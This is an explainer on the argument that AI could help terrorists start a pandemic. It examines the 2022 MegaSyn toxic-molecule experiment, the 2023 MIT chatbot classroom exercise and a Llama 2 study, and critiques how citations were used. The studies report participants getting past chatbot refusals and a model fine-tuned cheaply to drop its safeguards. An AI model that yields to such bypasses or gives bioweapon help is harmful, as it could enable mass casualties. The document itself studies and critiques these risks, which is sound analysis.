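# Bioterrorism as the leading example of AI risk in catastrophe reports, open statements and testimony

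## The argument that AI could help terrorists start a pandemic

AI-assisted bioterrorism is the deliberate release of a pathogen or biological toxin by people who are not acting for a state and have had help from an AI system. There was no known case when *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an explainer from the AI policy publication Transformer, came out in early 2026. It is still the lead example of AI misuse, the one that documents give first or at most length. In the usual scenario, a chatbot guides an angry individual step by step through starting an engineered pandemic, a worldwide outbreak of a pathogen that people made or modified.

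Politicians, technology leaders and journalists have all aired this argument. In November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions", according to Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had told Congress something similar that July. In December 2025 a House subcommittee devoted a hearing to AI and biosecurity, and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) collects excerpts from it. Technology leaders repeated the warning to Congress in 2026, as Williams (2026) reports in *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make*. In early December 2026 Bill Gates warned the incoming Congress of a "large-scale bioterrorism attack", according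 to Faisal (2026), in *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'*. The argument also appears in press articles such as Chivers (2026), *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*.

Those speakers have different expertise and interests. Five are nonprofits. The Center for AI Safety does research and advocacy on catastrophic risks from AI, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The Center for Humane Technology became known for criticizing social media and later turned to AI. SecureBio works on pandemic preparedness and tests AI models for biological risk. RAND, a much older research institution, advises governments. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are companies, although OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Both companies sell the kind of product they warn about, see test results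 that nobody else sees, and have a stake in any rules that result from the warnings.

### What the terms mean

Malicious use, or misuse, is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system. It does not include accidents or loss of control, which is when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop or correct. According to Faisal, Gates's letter is about human bad actors and explicitly not about machines turning on humanity. In most versions of the argument, the bad actor is a lone actor, meaning one person or a very small group without the backing of a state or a large organization.

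To judge whether AI makes such people more dangerous, researchers compare how well people do a task with an AI system and with only the internet and other ordinary resources. They call the improvement uplift. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives no uplift to somebody who already has the textbook and can use it. Uplift is also easy to quote misleadingly. If 2 in 100 people finish a task with the internet and 4 in 100 finish it with AI, the success rate has doubled, even though 96 in 100 still fail with AI.

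Much of the disagreement about uplift concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University professor who has interviewed scientists from the defunct American and Soviet weapons programs, told Matsakis that it matters greatly in biology because the raw material is so fragile. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes three kinds. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is muscle memory, such as knowing how to handle a pipette, and a chatbot may do little to help people acquire it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of poorly documented changes to a procedure that somebody could put into words. "Communal" tacit knowledge is spread among specialists in different fields. Sandbrink expected AI assistants to lower the barrier for weak and communal knowledge.

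Some researchers now doubt that tacit knowledge was ever so high a barrier. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested to *Transformer* that people call this knowledge tacit because no one can keep all the pieces in mind without years of experience, whereas a language model can. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), argues that safety assessments rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could still be right about the manual skill required, even if Götting is right that a model can help with troubleshooting.

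"AI" covers two kinds of software in this argument. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn from text. Biological design tools learn from biological data and predict or design proteins, genomes or similar things. Sandbrink, who coined the term "biological design tool", argued that chatbots mainly give more people the ability to cause harm that experts could already cause, while design tools increase how bad the harm could get. Design tools alone would give new capabilities to people who are already skilled. The combination is more dangerous because it could give those capabilities to less skilled people too.

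*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Many are open-weight, which means that anyone can download, run and modify them. But the tools are hard for amateurs to use. Transformer's writer, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure tool, and understood little of the results. This is becoming less of an obstacle because AI agents can now operate specialized tools for users.

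Still, many warnings combine the two risks in Sandbrink's scheme, describing an attacker without training (the chatbot risk) who releases a pathogen worse than anything in nature (the design-tool risk). A scenario that needs both is less likely than one that needs only one. In 2023, Sandbrink called terrorism with an optimized pathogen a "low-probability scenario" and the risks as a whole "still largely speculative".

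Outsiders cannot check all of the evidence, so the public has to take some of the most alarming claims on trust. Some of the secrecy is deliberate, because a full account of how well a chatbot assists with a weapon would be an information hazard, meaning true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, adds that a realistic study of AI help with weapons might violate national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments also classify much of the relevant data. Researchers therefore often, and sensibly, use "benign proxy tasks", such as growing low-risk bacteria, and infer from the results how much AI would help with a weapon.

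### The argument in five premises

The fullest recent statement of the argument is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay from early 2026 by Amodei, who heads an AI company. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, had already made every step of it. That paper is a risk taxonomy for a wide audience, which sorts the ways AI could cause harm into categories. The argument has five premises, though neither text numbers them.

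1. Some people want mass death. Hendrycks and colleagues point to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and hoped to bring about the end of the world. Past attacks and plots bear on this premise, and so do the things that users ask chatbots, although requests are hard to interpret. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, cites five cases that Anthropic disclosed: people who wanted Claude's help to make pathogens or toxins more dangerous had concealed which country they were in. People also hide their location to reach a service that is closed to them. And a wish to kill many people is not yet a wish to start a plague, which could infect the attacker and cannot easily pick its victims.

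2. Lack of knowledge is a main thing that stops them. For Amodei, the kind of person who could release a plague today is highly educated, disciplined and has a lot to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who might want to do it lacks the skill. The rival explanations are that would-be attackers lack materials, equipment, organization or patience, or that hardly anyone wants to do it. Close study of failed attempts could separate these, step by step, but there are few to study. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that history offers fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks. American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year and attacks remain very rare, a fact that fits Amodei's account and the shortage-of-motive account equally well.

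3. AI supplies that knowledge. This is the premise that experiments can test most directly, by giving some people a chatbot and others only the internet; the results so far are mixed. What matters is the kind of help. Amodei is less worried about a chatbot reciting facts than about one that coaches an average person through weeks or months of work and fixes mistakes along the way, much as technical support does. A quiz cannot settle that, and a hands-on trial in a laboratory comes closer. Evidence on safeguards belongs here too, because a model that knows the answer and reliably refuses to give it supplies nothing.

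4. One success is enough, because pathogens spread. A bomb kills the people near it, and anthrax does not pass readily from person to person. A contagious virus carries on without the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the omicron variant of COVID-19, which had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe 100 days after scientists detected and sequenced it. The evidence that matters comes from epidemiology and has little to do with AI. In particular, would a pathogen from an amateur's laboratory spread at all? Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Matsakis that virologists could not reliably predict the impact even of new strains of COVID-19, which they had studied intensely.

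5. Defense is slower than attack. A pathogen spreads on its own, Amodei argues, while defenders have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for enormous numbers of people very quickly. How long each of those steps takes is something people can measure, in real outbreaks and in exercises. So is the performance of protections that work against any germ, such as cleaner indoor air. DNA synthesis screening, which means checking orders for made-to-order genetic material and the customers who place them, could stop some attacks before there is anything to outrun.

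A better chatbot changes little if lack of knowledge is not what stops terrorists from starting a pandemic. If the pathogen they release fails to spread, the attack would be terrible but local rather than a pandemic.

### The idea before chatbots

The argument is older than ChatGPT. Amodei borrows a phrase from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned in 2000 that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would bring "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, turned the worry into a theory in 2019.

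In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People were lucky that nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret forever, and sooner or later somebody would have used such a bomb, then somebody else.

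Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal things, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half lasting over a decade.

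If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year making a biological agent that can kill billions in a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. He calls this scenario "moderately easy bio-doom." The more damage a single success does, the harder the task can be and still leave the world exposed. This is a more general form of the premise about contagion.

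Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people can make new pathogens today, and they treat the risk as proportional to that number. At a rate of one in a million, the expected number of people both able and willing is 0.03. If AI enlarged the pool a hundredfold, to 3 million, the expected number would be 3, and the chance of at least one such person would rise from about 3 percent to about 95 percent.

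That sum shows why people find the argument compelling, but it rests on a guess that willingness to start a pandemic is as common among trained biologists as among everyone else. Amodei thinks it is rarer among trained biologists, which would make people who gain the ability through AI more worrying than the experts. But these newcomers may lack the patience for months of laboratory work. Amodei considers this gap between what is possible and what violent people actually choose to do the best objection to the argument, though he replies that the motive "only has to materialize once".

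Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true. In a reply titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson was skeptical of the wider claim that small groups are becoming steadily more destructive, and said he had yet to see a data series that showed it. Accepting the hypothesis would also have serious consequences, because Bostrom's general remedy is surveillance close enough to catch anyone who starts preparing an attack. That part of the paper does include AI, but as a police tool, with algorithms monitoring the camera feeds.

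In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, estimated existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He discussed the estimates in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He put the existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours. The natural figure is low because humans have survived about 2,000 centuries of natural hazards. The engineered figure is more than 300 times higher because a person, unlike evolution, might aim to kill everyone.

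People often repeat Ord's 1 in 30 estimate without saying what it covers. It includes laboratory research and state weapons programs as well as terrorists, so it is not an estimate for bioterrorism alone, and Ord noted that cults have far fewer resources than armies. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes the book's own warning that the numbers show only "the right order of magnitude". The estimates for AI and engineered pandemics differ by a factor of three, so by that standard even the ranking of AI above pandemics is uncertain. A harsher critique, *Exaggerating the risks, part 13: Ord on biorisk*, argues that Ord gives too little support for the pandemic figures.

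Ord's list had separate entries for AI and engineered pandemics, and the danger from AI was loss of control. In the chatbot-and-terrorist scenario, AI instead makes the older risk of engineered pandemics worse. Ord addressed that possibility about four years after the book, in *The Precipice Revisited*. He wrote that language models do raise the risk of bioterrorism because they speed up the spread of biotechnology to less skilled people, which was already well under way, but that this "isn't a qualitative change in the risk of engineered pandemics".

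## The 2022 experiment that generated 40,000 toxic molecules

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, a small drug-discovery company reported that its software had taken under six hours to generate 40,000 molecules that might work as chemical weapons. People who write about AI and bioterrorism still cite the result, although the experiment involved no pathogens and no chatbot.

The company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for drugs for rare diseases. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had invited it to a conference to talk about how people might misuse AI drug-discovery tools. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez published the result in a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In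 its opening, they wrote that the idea of misuse "had never previously struck us", even though the company had worked on Ebola and on neurotoxins. Ekins reprints that opening in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides from later talks.

### How the experiment worked

The company's software, MegaSyn, proposes molecules, scores them, and uses the scores to find better candidates. Normally a molecule gains points if it seems likely to act on a chosen target in the body and loses points if a model predicts that it will be toxic. For the experiment, the researchers made the software add points for predicted toxicity instead. Urbina told Chemistry World that this meant flipping one inequality sign in the code.

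The change was small because the company had already built everything else. It had years of experience with toxicity models. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the company had also used MegaSyn to look for drugs that act on the same target as the nerve agent VX. Such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease. This time the researchers used MegaSyn to search for molecules like VX itself.

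Urbina left the program running overnight on a 2015 Mac. It produced 40,000 molecules that scored within a threshold the researchers had chosen, and a looser threshold would have given a larger number. VX and many other known chemical weapons were among them, although none of these had been in the training data. Urbina took this as a sign that the model had learned what matters for this kind of toxicity, and it is the best evidence that the output was more than noise. Many of the other molecules were new, and the software predicted that a good number of them would be more toxic than VX.

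That prediction is weaker than it sounds. The model estimates an LD50, the dose that would kill half of a group of test animals. It had learned mostly from pesticides, environmental toxins and drugs, and the new molecules were unlike anything in that collection. Urbina and his colleagues found this striking, but it is also a reason to trust the estimates less, since models usually do worse on molecules that do not resemble their training data. Urbina acknowledged to Chemistry World that there would be false positives, but thought there was a real possibility that something on the list was more potent than VX. At least one of the compounds was toxic, because the list included VX itself, although Sciencebase's *Whoops! AI might have invented 40000 new toxic nerve agents* raised the possibility that none was.

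Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, and the researchers did not check whether anyone could make them. Scientific American reports that they stopped the computer work there because they wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line.

So the experiment covers one early step toward a chemical weapon, and it is even less relevant to pandemics. A nerve agent does not spread from person to person, so the premise that one success is enough does not apply. The researchers were specialists using their own commercial tool, so the experiment does not show whether a chatbot could coach a novice. They also did not compare their results with what chemists could do without the software, so the experiment does not measure uplift.

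### How the story changed in the retelling

Although the experiment involved chemicals, it also appears in writing about biological risk. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it in the bioterrorism section of their overview for the Center for AI Safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, covers it under "Bio Risk". Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022) summarized it in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, which introduces a podcast with two of the experiment's authors for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

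| | The output | How toxic | Kind of weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four authors | 40,000 molecules "that scored within our desired threshold" | New ones "predicted to be more toxic" than publicly known agents | "Biochemical weapons" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | "40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents entirely on its own" | "May be deadlier than any chemical warfare agents discovered so far" | Chemical, in a section on bioterrorism |
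| Grey and Segerie | "40,000 potentially toxic molecules" | "Some more deadly than known chemical weapons" | Chemical, as evidence of "AI enabled biorisks" |
| Patja and colleagues | "Thousands of new biochemical weapons" | "Equally as toxic as, if not more toxic than" VX | "Biochemical weapons" |

Three retellings of the experiment leave out the word "predicted". Hendrycks and colleagues keep some of the doubt with "may be". Grey and Segerie call the molecules "potentially" toxic but then state flatly that some are deadlier than known weapons. Lawfare's podcast summary, the earliest of the three, goes furthest, describing the molecules as weapons and their toxicity as a fact. Nobody can know how toxic a molecule is before it has been made, and none of the three mentions that the researchers did not make any of the molecules.

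Hendrycks and colleagues added the phrase "entirely on its own". The researchers chose the goal, reversed the scoring, pointed the search toward VX and set the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues may mean only that the computer ran overnight without help, which is true. But their overview also covers AI systems that escape human control, so a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that the software decided what to look for. The four researchers who ran the experiment are partly responsible. They wrote that their work showed a "non-human autonomous creator" of a deadly chemical weapon to be "entirely feasible", which is too strong a conclusion to draw from a list of untested molecules.

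The researchers also helped to blur the line between chemical and biological weapons. They used the term "biochemical weapons" in their summary, and King's College London used it in the headline of its announcement, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). In the press, the term soon became "bioweapons". Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) is correct in its headline, but says in the text that the algorithms "can easily be inverted to develop bioweapons". Mind Matters (2022) said the experiment showed "how easy it might be to create a bioweapon, using AI".

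Hendrycks and colleagues never call the molecules biological, but they link the experiment to engineered pandemics through protein research. They write that AI already predicts protein structures better than people do, and that similar methods could help to develop deadlier and more transmissible pathogens. They may be right, but the experiment is poor evidence for this, because MegaSyn had to predict how a small molecule would act in the body, and predicting how well a new virus will spread is a different and much harder problem.

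*Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons* (Rosenzweig, 2022), also for Lawfare, misdescribes the experiment in two ways. Paul Rosenzweig, a former Department of Homeland Security official, quotes the researchers at length but inserts "new" in brackets before "molecules", which implies that the software invented all 40,000, including VX. He also describes a search for molecules with a high LD50, which would have turned up some of the least toxic ones, because a high LD50 means that it takes a lot of the substance to kill. Unlike the versions in the table, his does say that the researchers never tried to make what the software designed.

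### What the critics thought

Rosenzweig admits that making a molecule is harder than designing it, but sees "no reason—none at all" to think that poisons would be harder to make than drugs. Chris Bassil, who was training as a physician and researcher, made the same comparison in Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* but reached the opposite conclusion. A promising design still has to survive problems with stability, raw materials and manufacturing, which partly explain why AI had not produced miracle drugs. Bassil expected the same problems to hinder "apocalyptic poisons", at least in the near term. Given what people knew in 2022, Bassil had the stronger argument. The researchers who ran the experiment answered that software for planning how to make molecules was also improving.

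Chris von Csefalvay, who works with similar methods, gave the fullest critique in *A different shade of grey* (2022). He agreed that the experiment was easy and called it "trivial genius", because anyone in the field knew that an algorithm for lowering toxicity could also raise it. But he thought the chance of an AI-designed agent ever becoming more than a theoretical threat was "very, very low". His reasons were that no model could reliably judge whether a molecule could be made at reasonable cost, and that the software had not considered the other requirements, besides toxicity, that a usable weapon has to meet.

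He also asked why anybody would want a new nerve agent, because the existing ones are lethal enough and their antidotes should work just as well against new agents of the same type. Lisa Jarvis, in a column in The Japan Times (2022), quotes a similar point from Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes for *Science*, that attackers could save themselves a lot of trouble by using an existing agent. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at the University of Tennessee, told Chemistry World that "good synthetic chemists have been designing new molecules for a long time". He doubted that even more toxic molecules would make a qualitative difference.

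This objection is stronger than the one about manufacturing, because better software would not answer it. If VX is already deadlier than a terrorist needs, a list of deadlier molecules adds little. But von Csefalvay acknowledged that a new agent could be useful for reasons other than toxicity, for example if existing controls or detectors missed it. He said the 2022 models did not help with that.

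A shortage of designs may never have been what held people back. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Sarin shortcut* (2025) finds no public record of amateurs trying to make nerve agents, and attributes this to tight controls on the ingredients rather than a lack of chemical know-how. It also argues that AI is starting to change this. Still, its explanation for the past differs from Amodei's account of pandemics, in which missing knowledge is a main obstacle.

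Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University was less dismissive. She told Scientific American that generating so many hazardous candidates so quickly could still speed up the making of lethal weapons. But Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who stresses tacit knowledge, told the magazine that things that looked possible in theory had often failed in practice in past weapons programs. She thought new rules could be premature until somebody showed that the software could help to make a weapon.

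### A warning to their own profession

Urbina and his colleagues meant the paper mainly as a "wake-up call" to companies that use AI to find drugs, though much of this criticism treats it as a forecast of attacks. They had a good case that the field needed one. Urbina told Chemistry World that he had never seen a paper on machine learning and toxicity with a section on misuse, whereas some papers on new language models spent more than a page on it. The paper cited GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as an example to follow because OpenAI had at first kept a waiting list for access.

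Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was less surprised by the experiment than by how much it shocked drug designers. Reversing the score is an obvious thing to try for anyone looking for ways to abuse such a tool. It occurred to the team only as an afterthought, which showed Avin how far behind the field was.

The authors asked for better ethics training, controlled access to software like theirs and perhaps a hotline for reporting suspicious work. Von Csefalvay thought these measures would hamper honest researchers without stopping a determined state. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also criticized the proposals, arguing that good intentions and better training are not enough without attention to the social contexts scientists work in.

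A full description of the experiment would have been an information hazard. The researchers left out details, Spiez approved the text before they submitted it, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more, according to Ekins's slides. Kelsey Piper, writing in Vox, judged that publishing the warning had probably reduced the risk overall, because it gave scientists and policymakers something concrete to respond to.

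Policymakers responded to the paper. The authors briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in March 2022, and Lentzos told Scientific American that the work could be "a useful springboard for policy development". Ekins's slides list talks to government bodies and arms-control groups over the following months, and a phone call from the FBI. He also had second thoughts, writing in the slides that publication had got more people talking about misuse, "but should it have even happened?" He now advises researchers to weigh the benefits and risks before starting such a project, and worries that restrictions on AI could become part of a broader attack on science.

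## The 2023 classroom exercise with chatbots and pandemic pathogens

About a year after the paper on toxic molecules came out, people without scientific training spent an hour in a classroom at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asking chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise. Kevin Esvelt, of MIT and SecureBio, conceived the study and drafted the paper with help from GPT-4, one of the chatbots the participants questioned.

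### An hour with the chatbots

The exercise was part of a course called "Safeguarding the Future". Students and instructors formed three groups of three or four, and people with graduate-level training in the sciences did not take part. Each group had one computer with access to GPT-4 (for up to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and some open models. They could also use search engines on their own devices. The exercise involved no laboratory work, and the paper is based on what each group reported after 60 minutes.

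The chatbots named four viruses that experts already consider among the most threatening, including the smallpox and 1918 influenza viruses. They explained in general terms how scientists produce viruses, pointed to published procedures, and gave advice about equipment and materials, some of it about avoiding safety checks. They occasionally refused to answer two of the groups, both of which got past the refusals, and never refused the third.

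In their abstract, Soice and colleagues conclude that chatbots "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified", but they do not think anyone has identified such an agent yet. Smallpox would certainly spread, but they consider it out of reach for non-scientists. Most people have some immunity to the 1918 virus, and the other two viruses probably do not pass between people well enough. They admit that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics", but attribute this mostly to gaps in scientific knowledge. So even a student who followed the advice perfectly would probably not have started a pandemic, and the premise that one success is enough would not hold.

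The authors call the study a "qualitative classroom exercise" and say that they kept no detailed records. The students had also heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics, so they probably knew better what to ask than most people would.

Even so, the paper makes firm recommendations. Outside experts should test any language model larger than GPT-3 before its public release. Developers should leave the most dangerous publications out of their training data, which the authors think would remove less than 1 percent of PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. Companies that make DNA to order should screen all of it.

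### Why the exercise could not measure uplift

Suppose ten people who have never repaired a bicycle get a chatbot and an hour to find out how to fix slipping gears, and eight succeed. Whether the chatbot helped depends on how many similar people would have succeeded with a search engine instead. If only two out of ten would have, the chatbot helped a lot. If eight would have, it made no difference, and if all ten would have, it made things worse, perhaps by confidently giving bad advice.

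A success rate of eight out of ten is consistent with all three possibilities, and testing a thousand more people with the chatbot would not show which is true. Uplift is the difference between the success rates with and without the chatbot, and a study with one group measures only one of them. To measure the other, researchers need a control group of similar people who get the same task and the same hour but no chatbot.

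The MIT exercise had no such group. Its participants could also use search engines throughout, so their help came from both chatbots and web searches. They may have learned far more than they would have from the internet alone, or about the same amount.

A chatbot's safeguards have failed if it answers a question it is supposed to refuse, even if a Google search would have turned up the same information. The exercise was therefore decent evidence that safeguards were weak in early 2023, but it did little to show that this weakness made anyone more dangerous.

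### The follow-up with an open-weight model

That autumn, Esvelt and Emily Soice, the first author of the classroom paper, ran a larger study with other colleagues, reported in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). They recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants pretended to be bioterrorists and had one to three hours to find out how to get the 1918 influenza virus.

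They questioned two versions of Llama 2, then the largest open-weight language model, which Meta had released that summer. The "Base" version had Meta's safeguards. Other developers had tuned the "Spicy" version to answer anything, and the researchers had trained it further on virology papers.

The researchers told participants to be completely open about their evil intentions, although a real terrorist would not be. They did this so that Base could stand in for a future model with excellent safeguards, and Spicy for the same model after someone had removed them, since even a mediocre safeguard should catch a blatant request. Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instruction closely.

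Base almost always refused to help, while Spicy rarely did. All but one of the participants found Spicy much more useful. None of them learned enough to obtain the virus, although the researchers judged that one came very close. The researchers could get all the key information from Spicy in under an hour, but they already knew which of its answers were wrong.

Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models in the future will give more people the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards are. Part of this is well supported, since tuning the model to ignore its safeguards cost about $200, whereas training it from scratch would have cost millions, and a developer cannot take weights back once they are public.

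But the study compares a model that refuses with one that does not, so the second was unsurprisingly more helpful. It does not compare either model with a search engine. The participants wasted a lot of time on references and facts the models had made up, so some might have done better without the models. The researchers themselves had worked out several routes to the virus from publications and online material.

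They expected this objection, and replied that chatbots make information easier to find and understand, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". That is plausible, but they could have tested it by giving half the participants only a search engine and comparing how far each group got.

The 1918 virus was a responsible choice, but it limits the result in another way. After talking to virologists and other specialists, the researchers estimated about a 95 percent chance that the virus would fail to spread today.

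### A proposal for liability and insurance

Gopal and colleagues used their result to argue for a new kind of liability. They thought that under the European Union's draft AI Act, the developer of an open-weight model would probably not be liable if a terrorist used a modified version to start a pandemic. The person who had removed the safeguards would be liable, but that person might be unknown.

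They wanted the original developer to pay instead, much as the owner of a nuclear power plant pays for any damage it causes, regardless of fault. Lawmakers would define a catastrophe, for instance as a fraction of the deaths or economic damage from COVID-19. Any developer that released a model's weights, or let them leak, would be liable for a foreseeable catastrophe above that threshold, no matter who caused it, though lawmakers could cap the liability. Developers would have to carry insurance or face severe criminal penalties, and premiums would rise with the model's ability to help cause a catastrophe.

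The rule is attractive because the government would not have to decide which models are too dangerous to release. But insurers would have to make a similar judgment, and to set a fair premium they would need to know how much a model adds to the risk. Neither study had measured this. The rule would also apply only to weights that escape the developer's control, but the chatbots in the MIT exercise included GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI keeps private.

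### Tracing the citations

In the 2023 blog post *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn traced the biological citations in one policy paper back to their evidence. The paper was *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), in which Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued that some highly capable models will be too risky to release openly, at least at first. Bioweapons were one of their main examples. The lead author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization.

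1a3orn set two tests for evidence that open models are dangerous. It should show that a model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere (the "principle of substitution"), and that lack of this information is a significant part of what stops people from making bioweapons (the "blocker principle"). Censoring physics textbooks, for example, would do little to prevent nuclear weapons, because the main obstacle is probably getting refined uranium.

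Very little in the citations passed the test. Some citations were background on AI in chemistry. Anthropic had addressed substitution. After experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models, it said that a model without safeguards could speed up misuse compared with the internet alone, though the effect was "likely small today". But Anthropic had not published the data, and 1a3orn called the company's statements "more than zero evidence" but not a sound basis for policy.

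Sandbrink did no experiment and left open how much better chatbots are than search engines at teaching people about dangerous biology, so the remaining evidence was the MIT exercise. Seger and colleagues cite the exercise twice, for the claim that AI models may reduce the expertise that dangerous research requires and in their first recommendation. 1a3orn wrote that "a surprising number of citations ultimately lead back to a single, bad experiment", and also blamed a shared funder, Open Philanthropy.

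1a3orn tried a few Google searches and thought most of the alarming material from the exercise was easy to find. These searches are a rough substitute for the control group the exercise lacked, but not a fair one, because someone who has just read the paper knows what to search for.

The post also criticizes a change to the Llama study. Critics had complained that the researchers trained a model on public virology papers and then blamed the model for containing that information. A revised version of the study said this training had made no appreciable difference, but included no experiment to support this. If the claim is true, it supports the proposal to leave dangerous papers out of training data, since it suggests that people could not easily put the information back.

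The overview of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks and colleagues provides a short, complete example of how the exercise turned into policy advice:

1. Nine to twelve people question chatbots for an hour. They run out of time before they can ask a chatbot to take them through a laboratory procedure.
2. Soice and colleagues write up the groups' reports. They say that the chatbots identified detailed procedures, and they recommend removing dangerous publications from training data.
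3. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that systems like ChatGPT are capable of "providing step-by-step instructions" for creating the deadliest known pathogens.
4. In their list of suggestions they cite it again, this time for the advice that developers should find ways to "remove biological data from the training dataset" of general-purpose systems.

The second step describes finding other people's instructions, but the third describes providing them. The third step also omits the classroom, the hour and the small number of people. The citation in the fourth step leads to the same recommendation in the earlier paper, so it doesn't add the support it seems to. The advice could still be good, especially if its drawbacks are as small as Soice and colleagues think. But a policymaker who read the overview would find a fact and a recommendation, each with a reference, and could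 not tell that both came from the same short classroom exercise.

### The replies

The post drew a long discussion, and some of the criticism of 1a3orn was fair. The post describes Seger and colleagues as wanting to ban powerful open models, but commenters pointed out that their paper is about future models and that a footnote reads, "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky". On this view, it hardly matters to the paper's argument that the chatbots of 2023 were no better than Google.

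1a3orn conceded that the post should have paid more attention to this distinction, but replied that the paper is inconsistent. The same footnote disclaims any prediction of how risky the next generation of models will be, but an earlier passage describes it as "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable of extreme harm. The recommendations also include steps for governments to start on immediately. 1a3orn's argument is stronger, because forecasts about future models need evidence too, and it is hard to project a trend in uplift without having measured uplift at least once. One of the policy paper's coauthors agreed that the post made valid criticisms of the biological literature the paper cited.

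In another reply, a SecureBio employee wrote that people who work on biological risk often have evidence they consider too dangerous to share, and that outsiders cannot make sense of the field without taking this into account. The employee admitted that someone who has misinterpreted a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn answered that people who want laws based on secret information should be "absolutely above reproach" in their reasoning and should pay trusted critics to work with them.

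Information hazards are a good reason to leave out details, as Gopal and colleagues did when they withheld their chat logs. But these hazards do not explain the lack of a control group, because researchers can report how many people in each group succeeded without revealing what anyone found out.

The most important reply came from a Llama study author, who was not speaking for the whole team. Before the experiment, the team had discussed including a group with only Google but "for various reasons, decided against it". The author agreed that, without such a group, the study does not show that current open models significantly increase the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts.

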